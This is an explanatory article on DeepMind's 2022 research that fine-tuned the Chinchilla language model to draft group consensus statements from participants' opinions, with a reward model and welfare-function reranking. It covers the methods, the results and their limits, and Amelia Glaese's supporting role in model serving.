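# Amelia Glaese and the 2022 DeepMind paper on training a language model to draft consensus statements

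## Training for one typical user, and Glaese's part in the 2022 paper

In 2022 eleven researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a language model to help people who disagree find a statement they could all accept. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. This one took a political question and the typed opinions of each member of a small group, and drafted a statement for the group to endorse. The team started from Chinchilla, DeepMind's model of that year, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, reports the results. A successor, the Habermas Machine, followed in 2024.

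Amelia Glaese, who also goes by Mia, is the eighth of the consensus paper's eleven authors. Also in 2022, she was first author of the paper on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned from human ratings in the standard way. The consensus paper begins by criticising one assumption behind that method.

### Learning from comparisons

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, and the continuation may not be what the user wanted. Bakker (2023) gave an example in slides for an MIT talk also titled *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model supplies "Paris". If the prompt is instead a question about the capital of France, the model may produce a multiple-choice list of Lyon, Paris and Marseille. Such a list is likely to follow a question like that on the internet, but it doesn't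 help the person asking.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so by 2022 the usual remedy was to learn one from people. The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, $r$. The predicted chance that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

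$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero between two outputs' scores means either is equally likely to win, and a gap of 2 means the first should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model further so that it tends to produce outputs that score well. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a particular task. In reranking, they leave the model unchanged, have it write many candidates, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation once, during training, while reranking takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. Developers can also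 combine the two methods.

### What one score does to disagreement

The reward in the formula above depends on the prompt and the output but not on the person who made the choice, and training pools everyone's ratings.

Suppose 100 people compare drafts A and B, and 70 of them choose A. The best-fitting reward model puts the gap between the two scores at $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Those votes could arise in at least two ways. The drafts might be nearly equal, so that each person, asked repeatedly, would pick A seven times in ten. A is then a sensible choice for everybody, and the 30 votes for B are noise. Or 70 people might firmly prefer A while the other 30 just as firmly prefer B. A is then the wrong choice for the same 30 people every time, but the data and the reward model are the same as before, so training treats their considered view as noise. Reranking makes this starker because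 it uses only which score is higher, so in a contest between two drafts, a majority of 51 has the same effect as a majority of 99.

One way to tell noise from steady differences between people is to ask the same person twice, since variation in one person's answers is plausibly noise. Bakker and colleagues showed participants every statement twice and dropped the ratings of people whose answers were inconsistent, on the theory that those people were not paying attention.

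How much this matters depends on the task. Bakker and colleagues objected that existing methods treated preferences "as if they were homogeneous and static", meaning the same for everyone and fixed over time, though they thought the assumption reasonable for summarising an article. If two raters disagree about a summary, someone can check the article, and quite often one of the raters will have missed a sentence. Raters also have different tastes in length and tone, so even here the assumption is only roughly right. But two people can read everything written about one of the paper's own examples, "should we raise taxes on the rich?", and still answer differently because they care about different things. A model trained on pooled ratings on such a question will lean towards whichever side happened to have more raters.

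People who disagree about taxes may still agree that a good answer about taxes is accurate, clear and fair to both sides. A model trained for a typical user could learn to give that answer and serve most people decently. This works well for a chatbot that provides information, but not when the text itself has to take a position, as a group's joint statement usually must. The model then needs some estimate of how each member would react, which an average of other people's preferences can't provide. The 2022 system addressed this by giving the reward model the rater's own written opinion as an extra input, so that the same statement could score high for one person and low for another.

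### Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) introduced Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions built on Chinchilla. Sparrow could search Google and show a snippet of a web page as evidence for its answer. Raters picked the best of several replies. They also tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one of its 23 rules, which included bans on giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings, and then reported whether it had. The team trained a reward model on each set of judgements. One predicted which replies people would like, and the other estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a given rule. The team used both models in reinforcement learning and again in reranking, where Sparrow wrote eight replies and showed the best. Raters found 78% of its evidence-backed factual answers plausible and supported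 by the evidence, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese is listed first among the four of the paper's 34 authors who share equal credit, and she and Nat McAleese were the project's technical leads.

Sparrow's raters did not always agree about whether it had broken a rule, and the team's main answer was to ask narrower questions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.53 when raters judged specific rules about harm, and 0.37 when they judged the same conversations for harm in general. A good part of the disagreement therefore came from the vagueness of the general question, but 0.53 is still far from perfect agreement. Glaese and colleagues attributed the rest partly to raters' lack of context and partly to disagreements "inherent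 to human judgement", and they trained on the pooled ratings. In one comparison of two ways to detect rule-breaking, where two raters had judged each conversation, they counted a rule as broken if either rater thought so. This is a sensible safety margin, but it also removes the disagreement from the data.

The Sparrow researchers wrote that a primary goal of having explicit rules was to let many groups, including users and people affected by the system, have a say in what counts as good speech. They acknowledged that they had written their own rules themselves, in consultation with domain and legal experts, and called for wider participation in future. They also pointed out that the same method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, which makes it important who controls the rules. However, these points concern who writes the rules. Once the rules are written, Sparrow has a separate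 score for each rule but no separate scores for different people.

Sparrow seems to be a fair example of training for one typical user. One of Bakker's slides describes the goal of existing methods as pleasing "a prototypical person" and cites the Sparrow paper at the bottom. That alone is thin evidence, since the same citations appear on the next slide, which is about groups of diverse users, and may only be a list of papers that use the general recipe. The consensus paper provides firmer evidence. In it, Bakker and colleagues cited Sparrow among the works that improve models by having people rate or compare outputs, and in the next paragraph they criticized methods that treat preferences as the same for everyone. The description also fits the method used to train Sparrow.

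Glaese therefore co-wrote both an example of the approach and a departure from it within the same year, as did McAleese, John Aslanides, Martin Chadwick and Lucy Campbell-Gillingham. The two projects had different aims, so the difference in approach doesn't show that they changed their minds. Who is asking matters much less for a chatbot that looks up facts than for a system that writes a joint statement on taxes.

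### What Glaese contributed

The consensus paper ends with a list of who did what, under eleven headings. Glaese is listed under only one, "model serving infrastructure", which she built with Hannah Sheahan, Martin Chadwick, Michiel Bakker and John Aslanides. The other headings include conceptualisation, experiment design, model training, the reranking scheme, data collection, data analysis and writing.

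Bakker, Chadwick and Sheahan led the work. They are listed first, with a note that they contributed equally. At least two of them appear under every contribution heading except the question dataset, which Bakker made with Christopher Summerfield, and operations, which Campbell-Gillingham ran. The five people listed for the original idea are the three lead authors, Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. Summerfield also held a post at the University of Oxford, and Botvinick held one at University College London.

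Serving a model means keeping it running on suitable machines so that other software can send it text and get an answer back in reasonable time. Many studies don't need quick answers. A team that wants ratings of article summaries, for example, can generate the summaries one week and find people to rate them the next. Bakker and colleagues could not separate the steps this way, because each statement drew on opinions that participants had to type first, and those same participants had to rate it.

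In each session, the members of a group, each at their own computer, had five minutes to write their opinions on a question. The software sent the opinions to the model, and everyone saw a waiting page for 20 to 120 seconds, depending on the experiment. The group then rated the statements and moved on to the next question. For each statement that the main system showed, the language model wrote 16 drafts, and the reward model scored every draft once for each opinion, which makes 80 scores for a group of five. In some of the sessions that gathered training data, the model wrote 48 drafts, with 16 based on three of the opinions, 16 on four and 16 on all five. About 20 groups took part at a time, so if they all finished writing together, the model had to produce nearly a thousand drafts at once.

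The size of the model made this harder. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, far more than a single chip of the time could hold, so the model had to run across many chips. For fine-tuning, which needs more memory than serving does, the team spread it over 64 cores of Google's TPU v3 processors. The reward model was a second copy of Chinchilla and needed just as much memory. If either model had stalled, a hundred paid participants would have been left waiting.

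Glaese and Aslanides had both worked on model serving for Sparrow, which also ran on Chinchilla and had to answer people live. That probably explains why they appear only under this heading in the consensus paper's list, although the list gives no reasons. The experiments depended on this work, but it was engineering support. Others conceived, designed and wrote up the study, so credit for the idea of training for disagreement and for the paper's conclusions belongs to them, not to Glaese.

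She has since moved to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under her and expanded her title to VP of Research and Safety, a new role, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, drawing on a story in Wired. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) gave the same account, with a statement from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Gizmodo described her at the time as a vice president and head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. A brief search found no public remarks by her on raters who disagree or on whose values a model should follow.

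## How the system turned opinions into a statement

The team needed thousands of political questions. Bakker and colleagues wrote 152, such as whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK, and used Chinchilla to generate 3,500 others. Each time, they gave the model ten of the 152, picked at random, and had it continue the list. They kept a new question if it was longer than 15 characters, contained the word "should" and didn't repeat an earlier one. The final set did not include the original 152.

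The team then checked all 3,500 questions and threw out 578. Some made no sense, assumed something false, needed technical knowledge or concerned decisions for other countries to make. Others were too narrow or too broad to argue about. The team also removed questions that proposed violence or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views about, for example, race, religion or sex. That was a sensible precaution with groups of strangers, but it probably removed some of the questions on which common ground is hardest to find. The remaining 2,922 covered topics such as junk food taxes, prisons, plastic bags and speed limits.

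A system might do well on new questions only because it had trained on very similar ones, so the team held out whole topics for testing. They used software that converts each question into 512 numbers, with similar questions getting similar numbers, and grouped the questions accordingly. They set aside 14 topics, containing 302 questions, and another 300 questions from the remaining topics, which left 2,320 for training. Bakker and colleagues give the total as 110 topics in the main text and 125 in the appendix. The slides for the MIT talk show 111 topics plus the 14 held out, for a total of 125, so the main text's figure may be a slight miscount of the topics that weren't held out.

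### Opinions and ratings

The team recruited 3,211 people in the UK through an online platform and sorted them into 746 groups of four or five. Of these people, 1,524 supplied training data and 1,687 took part in the tests. Pay averaged £15 an hour, and the whole study cost about £46,000. Each session lasted up to an hour and covered four questions. The team recruited new people for every session to get a wider range of opinions.

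For each question, participants rated their agreement with a bare position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", which showed the team how divided the group was. They wrote their own opinions in 10 to 200 words without looking anything up, and the software blocked pasting. Then they rated each candidate statement, a draft that a model had produced for the group, from 1 to 7 for agreement ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and from 1 to 7 for quality ("terrible" to "excellent").

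Participants rated every candidate twice, and Bakker and colleagues compared the two rounds using a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the answers are identical and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. They required a score of at least 0.6, which kept 1,028 of the 1,524 people in the training data. In early batches, people's scores had formed two clusters, one on either side of roughly 0.6, which fits the idea that the lower cluster wasn't paying attention. But people who are torn about a question may also rate a statement differently the second time, so the filter probably removed some ambivalent people along with the careless ones, and ambivalent people are relevant to a system meant to find compromises.

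In the training sessions, each participant rated six candidate statements per question. Without telling participants, the software based two of the statements on everyone's opinions, two on all but one person's and two on all but two people's. So people often rated statements generated without their own opinions. This gave the team examples based on different numbers of opinions, and presumably more examples of statements that people disliked.

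### Teaching the model to write statements

Chinchilla generated the first candidate statements before any fine-tuning. The team wrote a prompt for which a consensus statement was the natural continuation. It first described a citizens' jury, a panel of ordinary people who discuss a public issue and report their conclusions. It then gave the question and all the opinions, and ended with the line "After a good debate, the citizen's jury came to the following consensus view:". For later batches, the team began the prompt with three complete examples, taken from candidates that had already scored well.

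To fine-tune Chinchilla, the team collected the candidate statements that participants had rated highly for quality and trained the model to produce them from the same questions and opinions. The model had generated all of these statements, and people only rated them. Bakker and colleagues thought that statements written by human experts could also have worked, but they cited earlier research on summaries in which a model trained on human examples could end up copying them, including the poor ones, at the expense of the real goal.

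The team went through this process twice. The first round produced 1,525 training statements. The fine-tuned model then wrote candidate statements for new groups, which produced another 2,355, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of Chinchilla on all 3,880. They shuffled the order of the opinions on every pass through the data so the model would not favour the first one. They stopped after two rounds because more data would have been expensive and the second round improved the models only a little.

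The main text and the appendix give different quality cut-offs for the statements used. In the main text, Bakker and colleagues say they used statements with a mean quality rating of 6 or higher. According to the appendix, they trained the model on statements with a mean rating above 5 and applied the cut-off of 6 only to those they used to check its progress. The appendix is probably right, since they also report there that they tried five cut-offs between 4 and 6 and that 5 worked best.

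The team had both quality and agreement ratings, but trained the consensus-writing model on the quality ratings because they wanted it to keep producing a variety of stances. Suppose a group splits three to two over a ban. A model trained on the statements that past groups agreed with most might learn one safe kind of answer, perhaps a mild version of the majority's view, and produce 16 near-copies of it, leaving little to choose between. A model trained on well-written statements of all kinds might produce a ban, a partial ban, no ban, and no ban with better enforcement of existing rules. A later step could then work out which of these the group would accept. The quality ratings probably still depended partly on agreement, because people tend to think better of the writing when they agree with the conclusion.

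### Predicting one person at a time

The generator took every opinion in the group as input so that its candidate statements could accommodate all of them. The later step relied on the reward model, which was Chinchilla with one extra layer to produce a score. This model took as input the question, one candidate statement and only one person's opinion, and its score estimated how much that person would agree with the statement.

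This design fits the data because participants rated each candidate with the question, their own opinion and the candidate on the screen, so the reward model works from much the same information as the person whose rating it predicts. It can also handle a group of any size by running more times. Most importantly, it keeps each person's score separate. A reward model that read all the opinions and returned one score for the group would have had to learn how to trade one member's approval against another's, and the team could not have changed that without retraining it. However, the reward model can't account for how people respond to each other. Someone might accept a compromise more readily after learning that everyone else in the group disagrees with them, but the predicted score would be the same.

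The team trained the reward model on pairs of statements in the standard way. Six candidates make 15 pairs, and the person's agreement ratings show which statement in each pair they preferred. In the main text, Bakker and colleagues say they removed ties. The appendix describes a stricter filter that also removed pairs rated only one point apart, such as a 6 and a 7, because training was faster and gave better results without them. After filtering, the team had 6,639 pairs from the first round and 3,795 from the second, or 10,434 in total.

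Bakker and colleagues compared the reward model with six crude ways to guess which statement a person would prefer, including picking the longer one and picking the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The reward model did better than all six. The second round of data raised its accuracy by only about 1%.

### Choosing one statement out of 16

Once the reward model has scored all 16 candidates for each member, the system has to turn the several scores for each candidate into one, so that it can rank the candidates and show the group the best. Economists call a rule for doing this a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

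$$
\begin{aligned}
W_\alpha &= \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\cdots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ from 0 upwards except 1}\\
W_1 &= (u_1\,u_2\cdots u_n)^{1/n}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in the group, $u_i$ is the utility of person $i$, meaning how much that person likes the candidate, and $W_\alpha$ is the group's score. A higher $\alpha$ penalizes inequality more, giving more weight to the least satisfied people.

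When $\alpha=0$, both exponents equal 1 and the formula is the ordinary mean. This is the utilitarian rule.

The formula has a second line because the first would require dividing by zero when $\alpha=1$. The second line is the limit of the first as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If $s=1-\alpha$ is close to 0, $u_i^s$ is approximately $1+s\ln u_i$, so the mean in the brackets is approximately $1+sL$, where $L$ is the mean of the logarithms $\ln u_i$. When $1+sL$ is raised to the power $1/s$, the result approaches $e^L$ as $s$ approaches 0, and $e^L$ is the geometric mean, which is the Nash rule.

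As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $W_\alpha$ approaches the lowest utility in the group. Call the lowest utility $m$ and write $p=\alpha-1$. Then

$$
W_\alpha=m\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{m}{u_i}\right)^{p}\right]^{-1/p}.
$$

Each fraction $m/u_i$ is at most 1, and at least one equals 1, so the expression in brackets lies between $1/n$ and 1. $W_\alpha$ therefore lies between $m$ and $m\,n^{1/p}$. As $p$ grows, $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so $W_\alpha$ approaches $m$. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by the position of its worst-off members.

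Bakker and colleagues justified this family by noting that any rule satisfying "six desirable axioms" belongs to it. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) lists six axioms that single out the same family. If one person becomes better off and nobody else changes, the score should rise. The rule should treat everyone alike and have no sudden jumps. The choice between two options shouldn't change if everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, and it shouldn't depend on the utility of people who are equally happy with both. Other things being equal, the rule should prefer the more equal outcome. These requirements are mild, and they leave open the value of $\alpha$, which people are most likely to argue about. The Rawlsian rule, which is the limit of the family, doesn't quite meet the first axiom, because the minimum doesn't change when someone other than the worst-off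 person becomes happier.

The main system, SFT-Utilitarian (SFT is short for supervised fine-tuning), uses $\alpha=0$. Because reranking happens after the candidates are written, the team could switch to another rule without retraining anything. To prepare for this, they varied $\alpha$ at random when they chose which candidates the training participants would rate. Reranking can only pick from the 16 candidates it has. Later researchers have tried to search more directly for a good wording. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), for example, compares search methods by how well the resulting statement suits the least satisfied member.

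### Smoking at home

One group of four considered whether to ban smoking in the home. The first member opposed a ban because they thought the police could never enforce it, but said people should be discouraged from smoking near children. The second also opposed it, saying it was none of the government's business. The third wanted smoking banned everywhere because of the burden on the health service. The fourth wanted a ban only around children and otherwise saw the home as private.

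The group rated statements from four versions of the system. SFT-Utilitarian's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, where it would let people decide for themselves. The statement from SFT-Base, the same fine-tuned model without reranking, proposed a ban in homes with children. The other two came from Chinchilla without fine-tuning. The few-shot statement, generated with examples in the prompt, supported a ban, and the zero-shot statement, generated without examples, opposed it. The table below lists the four members' agreement ratings in order and uses them as the utilities in the formula.

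| Version | Ratings | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-Utilitarian | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 5.21 | 3 |
| SFT-Base | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 3.72 | 2 |
| Few-shot | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 3.22 | 2 |
| Zero-shot | 3, 3, 5, 3 | 3.5 | 3.41 | 3 |

SFT-Utilitarian's statement ranks above SFT-Base's under all three rules, so for this pair it doesn't matter which rule the team chose. The statement reflects the majority's view and includes a ban in public places as a concession to the third member. That member still somewhat disagreed, so it isn't a consensus in the everyday sense.

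Oddly, all three opponents of a ban somewhat disagreed with the zero-shot statement, which also opposed a ban, while the one supporter somewhat agreed with it. The wording may have put people off, or the ratings may just be noisy. Either way, one group's ratings can't support broad conclusions.

The rules rank SFT-Base and zero-shot differently. SFT-Base has the higher mean and geometric mean, but zero-shot has the higher minimum. Suppose one statement gets ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another gets 5 from everybody. The first has the higher mean (5.5 to 5), but the second has the higher geometric mean (5 to 4.30) and the higher minimum (5 to 1). The second scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.49, so even a moderate dislike of inequality is enough to favor it. In the team's experiments, though, the choice of rule made no measurable difference to the ratings.

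### What the predicted scores can and can't compare

The system chooses a statement using the reward model's predictions, because people give real ratings only after it has chosen. These predicted scores aren't on the 1-to-7 rating scale and can be negative. The mean and the minimum work with negative numbers, but the geometric mean and most other members of the family need positive ones, so the scores have to be converted first. Bakker and colleagues don't describe a conversion in their methods section or appendix.

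Comparing scores between people raises a deeper difficulty. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable, meaning that the size of a score matters and that a 5 for one person is worth as much as a 5 for another. But each training pair came from one person judging two statements on the same question, and training used only the gap between the two scores. If the reward model added 15 to every score for one person's opinion on a question, the gaps would not change and the model would fit the data equally well.

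This doesn't affect the result under the utilitarian rule but can change it under the Rawlsian one. In slides for the MIT talk, Bakker and colleagues gave an example with three people, in which statement A scores −10, 9 and 10 and statement B scores 0, 3 and 5. A has the higher mean, by a third of a point, and B has the higher minimum. Adding 15 to both of the first person's scores changes A's scores to 5, 9 and 10 and B's to 15, 3 and 5. A still has the higher mean by the same amount, but it now has the higher minimum too. In practice one network produces everybody's scores, so it may well keep them on roughly the same level, but nothing in the training data ensures this.

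The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. The reward model learned only which of two statements each person preferred, so ratings of 7 and 1 produced the same kind of example as ratings of 6 and 4. Its scores could still partly reflect the strength of a preference, but only indirectly, because people's choices are more predictable when they feel strongly. The utilitarian rule depends on the sizes of the gaps, because it lets a large gain for one person outweigh small losses for several others.

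Some of the same researchers later became more doubtful about comparing strength of preference between people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it a "questionable assumption" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and add that it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

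## What the 2022 experiments found

The team tested the system on new groups, whose members wrote opinions and rated statements as before. Of the 1,687 participants, 1,164 passed the consistency filter. The main measure was the win rate, which compared two systems' statements for each group and question. A system won if its statement had the higher average agreement rating from the group's members, and ties were ignored. A win rate of 50% means that the two systems did equally well.

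### Against other versions of the model

The largest test compared SFT-Utilitarian with the three versions from the smoking example: SFT-Base, which lacks the reranking, and Chinchilla prompted with and without examples. It had 530 participants for new questions on topics covered in training and 267 for topics held out of training. Bakker and colleagues found that groups preferred SFT-Utilitarian's statements to those of prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. The advantage over SFT-Base was smaller, probably a win rate of about 60%, since the appendix compares it to a 59.4% rate from another test. Only the reranking separates these two versions, so the smaller advantage better measures what the reward model added.

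Win rates measure how often one statement beats another, but not by how much. If five people rate one statement 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3 and another 6, 5, 5, 5 and 3, the first wins, although nobody has switched between agreeing and disagreeing. The team also fitted a regression to the individual ratings, adjusting for the fact that some people and some questions had higher ratings than others. On held-out topics, which the model had not trained on, the coefficient for SFT-Utilitarian over SFT-Base was 0.26, or about 30% greater odds of a higher rating. The coefficient for SFT-Base over few-shot Chinchilla was 0.35, or about 42% greater odds. Both improvements are moderate. The two prompted versions did not differ reliably.

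### Divisive questions

A system can score well by writing sensible statements for people who already agree. Bakker and colleagues therefore looked separately at divisive questions, on which at least one group member had taken the opposite side from the others before seeing any statement. On familiar topics, 50.6% of questions were divisive, compared with 37.1% on held-out topics, so the held-out topics were easier in that respect.

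The team then counted the rounds (one group answering one question) in which every member at least somewhat agreed with a version's statement. The table gives Bakker and colleagues' results for divisive questions.

| Version | Rounds with unanimous support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-Utilitarian | 40.8% | 35.4–46.2% |
| SFT-Base | 31.9% | 26.8–36.9% |
| Few-shot | 31.6% | 26.4–36.6% |
| Zero-shot | 33.8% | 28.7–39.2% |

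This gain looks much smaller than the win rates. The main system won everyone over in about one more of every 11 divisive rounds than few-shot Chinchilla did, and one more of every 14 than zero-shot Chinchilla did. The intervals for the main system and zero-shot Chinchilla overlap, so that difference is less certain than the win rates, though it could still be real.

The two measures are consistent. A group becomes unanimous only when its last holdout moves from neutral or below to "somewhat agree". A statement that moves a supporter from 5 to 6, or an opponent from 2 to 3, raises the average and may win the comparison, but the group is no closer to unanimous support.

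The table also separates the effects of the two training stages. SFT-Base did no better than prompted Chinchilla on this measure, although people rated its statements higher. Fine-tuning on well-rated writing seems to have improved the statements without making unanimity more common. The whole gain in unanimity came with reranking, which fits the design, since only the reward model learned from agreement ratings.

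In slides for the MIT talk, Bakker and colleagues gave 40.8% as the share of statements that won unanimous agreement, but in the appendix it is the share of rounds. The widths of the appendix's confidence intervals suggest about 320 divisive rounds and about 630 statements from each version, so each version probably had two attempts per round. If so, the chance that any one statement would satisfy everybody was below 40.8%.

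The system did better on a second measure. 65.6% of SFT-Utilitarian's statements were less divisive than the bare position the group had rated at the start, compared with 58.8% for SFT-Base, 53.1% for few-shot and 54.6% for zero-shot. However, in the appendix the team defines divisiveness on different scales for the two kinds of text, so that an evenly split group scores 0 on a position and 0.5 on a statement. The team doesn't explain there how it matched the scales, so it is hard to say what "less divisive" means here.

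### Against people's own opinions

Instead of using the model, a group could adopt whichever member's opinion the others liked best. To compare these approaches, the team had participants rate both the model's statements and opinions written by people. Groups preferred the model's statements 78% of the time on average, and 65% of the time when the team compared only the best statement with the best opinion.

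The second comparison is more demanding, because somebody will disagree with an average opinion on a divisive question. But the people who wrote the opinions had five minutes to give their own views. They weren't asked to write something the whole group could accept, which is what the model was trained to do. The result therefore shows that a drafted statement is usually a better basis for agreement than any one member's first contribution, but not that the model writes better compromises than a person would. To test that, the team would have needed people to read all the opinions and draft a statement for the group.

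### Leaving someone out

A bland statement might have earned good ratings without drawing much on what the members wrote. To check this, the team left some members' opinions out of the model's input without telling them. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less, on the seven-point scale, than members whose opinions were included. The slides give the difference as 0.5, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.7.

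Half a point is half the distance from "neutral" to "somewhat agree", so including a person's opinion made a noticeable but not dramatic difference. When people's opinions were left out, their ratings of the statements' quality did not fall in the same way. This suggests that the statements moved away from those people's views, and makes it unlikely that the model simply wrote worse with fewer opinions to work with.

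### A model fifty times smaller

For another test, with 224 participants, the team fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion parameters and gave it a reward model of the same size. The full-size SFT-Utilitarian beat this small version only 59.4% of the time. Size mattered far more without fine-tuning, as Chinchilla beat the small model 84.7% of the time when both used zero-shot prompts. The small fine-tuned system beat full-size Chinchilla with either kind of prompt about three-quarters of the time.

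The small model, however, was trained on statements that the large one had written and people had rated. Bakker and colleagues thought the quality of this data might explain the small model's good performance, and that starting from scratch with the small model would probably have taken more data. They suggested using a large model to produce the first training examples and a small one afterwards. The small model's weights take up about 3 gigabytes instead of 140, so a team could run it without most of the serving infrastructure that Glaese and her colleagues had to build.

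### Three rules and no reliable difference

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule mattered by having the same fine-tuned model produce statements under the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules, then scoring people's actual ratings by each rule. If the design worked as intended, the utilitarian statements would have the highest mean rating, the Nash statements the highest geometric mean and the Rawlsian statements the highest minimum.

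None of the rules had the expected advantage. The confidence interval excluded the chance level in only one of the nine comparisons (three pairs of rules, each scored three ways). In that one, the utilitarian statements had a higher minimum than the Rawlsian ones, the opposite of what was expected. If the comparisons had been independent, at least one interval would have excluded the chance level by luck about 37% of the time, so the reversal probably deserves little weight.

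The researchers' explanation is that the utilitarian rule already helps the least satisfied member. In the main experiments, reranking by the mean also raised the lowest rating in the group, so the three rules may have selected mostly the same statements. This is plausible because the rules can only select different drafts when one draft is better for some members and worse for others. With 16 drafts from the same model, one may often be the best or nearly the best for everybody.

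Bakker and colleagues don't discuss another possible explanation. The reward model learned only from gaps between one person's scores, so adding a constant to all of that person's scores changes neither the training loss nor the utilitarian ranking. It can, however, change the Rawlsian and Nash rankings. Suppose a group of two has to choose between statement A, with scores of 9 and 1, and statement B, with scores of 4 and 4. The Rawlsian and Nash rankings both favor B, but adding 10 to the second person's scores makes both favor A.

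| Added constant | Scores for A | Scores for B | Higher mean | Higher geometric mean | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 1 | 4, 4 | A | B | B |
| 10 for the second person | 9, 11 | 4, 14 | A | A | A |
| 10 for both people | 19, 11 | 14, 14 | A | A | B |

All three rows fit the training data equally well. In the first, the choice of rule matters, and in the second it doesn't.

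Economists have long known that the rules need different information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, utilitarianism only requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, while maximin, the Rawlsian rule, requires levels to be comparable. Prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to people with low scores, also need a meaningful zero. The Nash rule needs one too, because multiplying scores makes sense only if zero is in the right place.

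The third row of the table matters because the Nash rule only works with positive scores, and the paper doesn't describe how the team converted negative ones. The obvious fix is to add the same constant $C$ to everyone's scores, but this changes the rule. When $C$ is large, $\ln(C+r)$ is approximately $\ln C + r/C$, so ranking statements by the geometric mean is almost the same as ranking them by the ordinary mean. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) explicitly add such a constant in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a theoretical study of learning from several parties' preferences. They note that the constant cancels from every comparison, but that different constants may still lead to different decisions. If Bakker and colleagues added a large constant, their Nash and utilitarian systems would have picked nearly the same statements.

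It is unclear how much of the null result this explains, since one network scored everybody and may have kept their scores at comparable levels. Ordinary prediction error could also have blurred the differences between the rules. The Rawlsian rule depends on a single predicted score, the lowest, while the utilitarian rule averages four or five, so some of the errors cancel. Counting how often the three rules picked the same draft would be a useful first check. If they nearly always did, the authors are probably right that the rules favour much the same statements, unless a large constant had made two of the rules almost identical. If they often picked different drafts and people's ratings still showed no difference, errors in the score levels or the predictions would be the more likely cause.

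The null result doesn't show that the choice of rule never matters. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) compared voting rules, using ChatGPT to generate statements and simulate the preferences of different personas. Some standard rules, including plurality, could pick statements that did poorly on the paper's measure of common ground, while a method designed around that measure did well. These rules used rankings, as the Habermas Machine did after the 2022 experiments, so added constants could not affect them.

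Reranking may also have had too few good drafts to choose from. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson tried two ways to satisfy the least satisfied member. One was to write four complete statements and keep the best; the other was to search for a good statement while writing it, keeping the four most promising partial versions at each step. The search averaged 2.87 on a measure of how poorly the statement fits that member's view (lower is better), while picking from complete statements averaged 6.35. Both methods had the same goal, so the improvement came from searching more widely. But the comparison covered only three questions, and a language model computed the measure, which the search had also optimised. It is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

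### Is it a consensus?

The appendix includes an example that the team picked at random from the divisive questions in the model-size test. A group of five considered whether the government should subsidise house prices. The first member said yes, if the budget allowed it after priorities such as the health service. The second and third wanted subsidies for people in work. The fifth supported subsidies as long as wages stayed so low compared with house prices. The fourth said "No", arguing that prices find their own level and that subsidies would take away the incentive to work hard and save.

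SFT-Utilitarian's statement began by saying that the group believed the government should subsidise house prices. The remaining four sentences copied the third member's opinion word for word, including the first person singular, so a statement on behalf of five people contains the words "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle".

The choice had some merit because the third member's opinion was fairly central. That member supported subsidies, but not for people out of work, which might have eased the fourth member's worry about incentives. But the statement left out the first member's condition about the budget and the fifth member's point about wages, and it contradicted the fourth member's position. The appendix gives no ratings for this example, so it is unclear whether the fourth member accepted the statement. Judging only by its wording, the statement seems to be one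 person's opinion that most of the others could probably accept.

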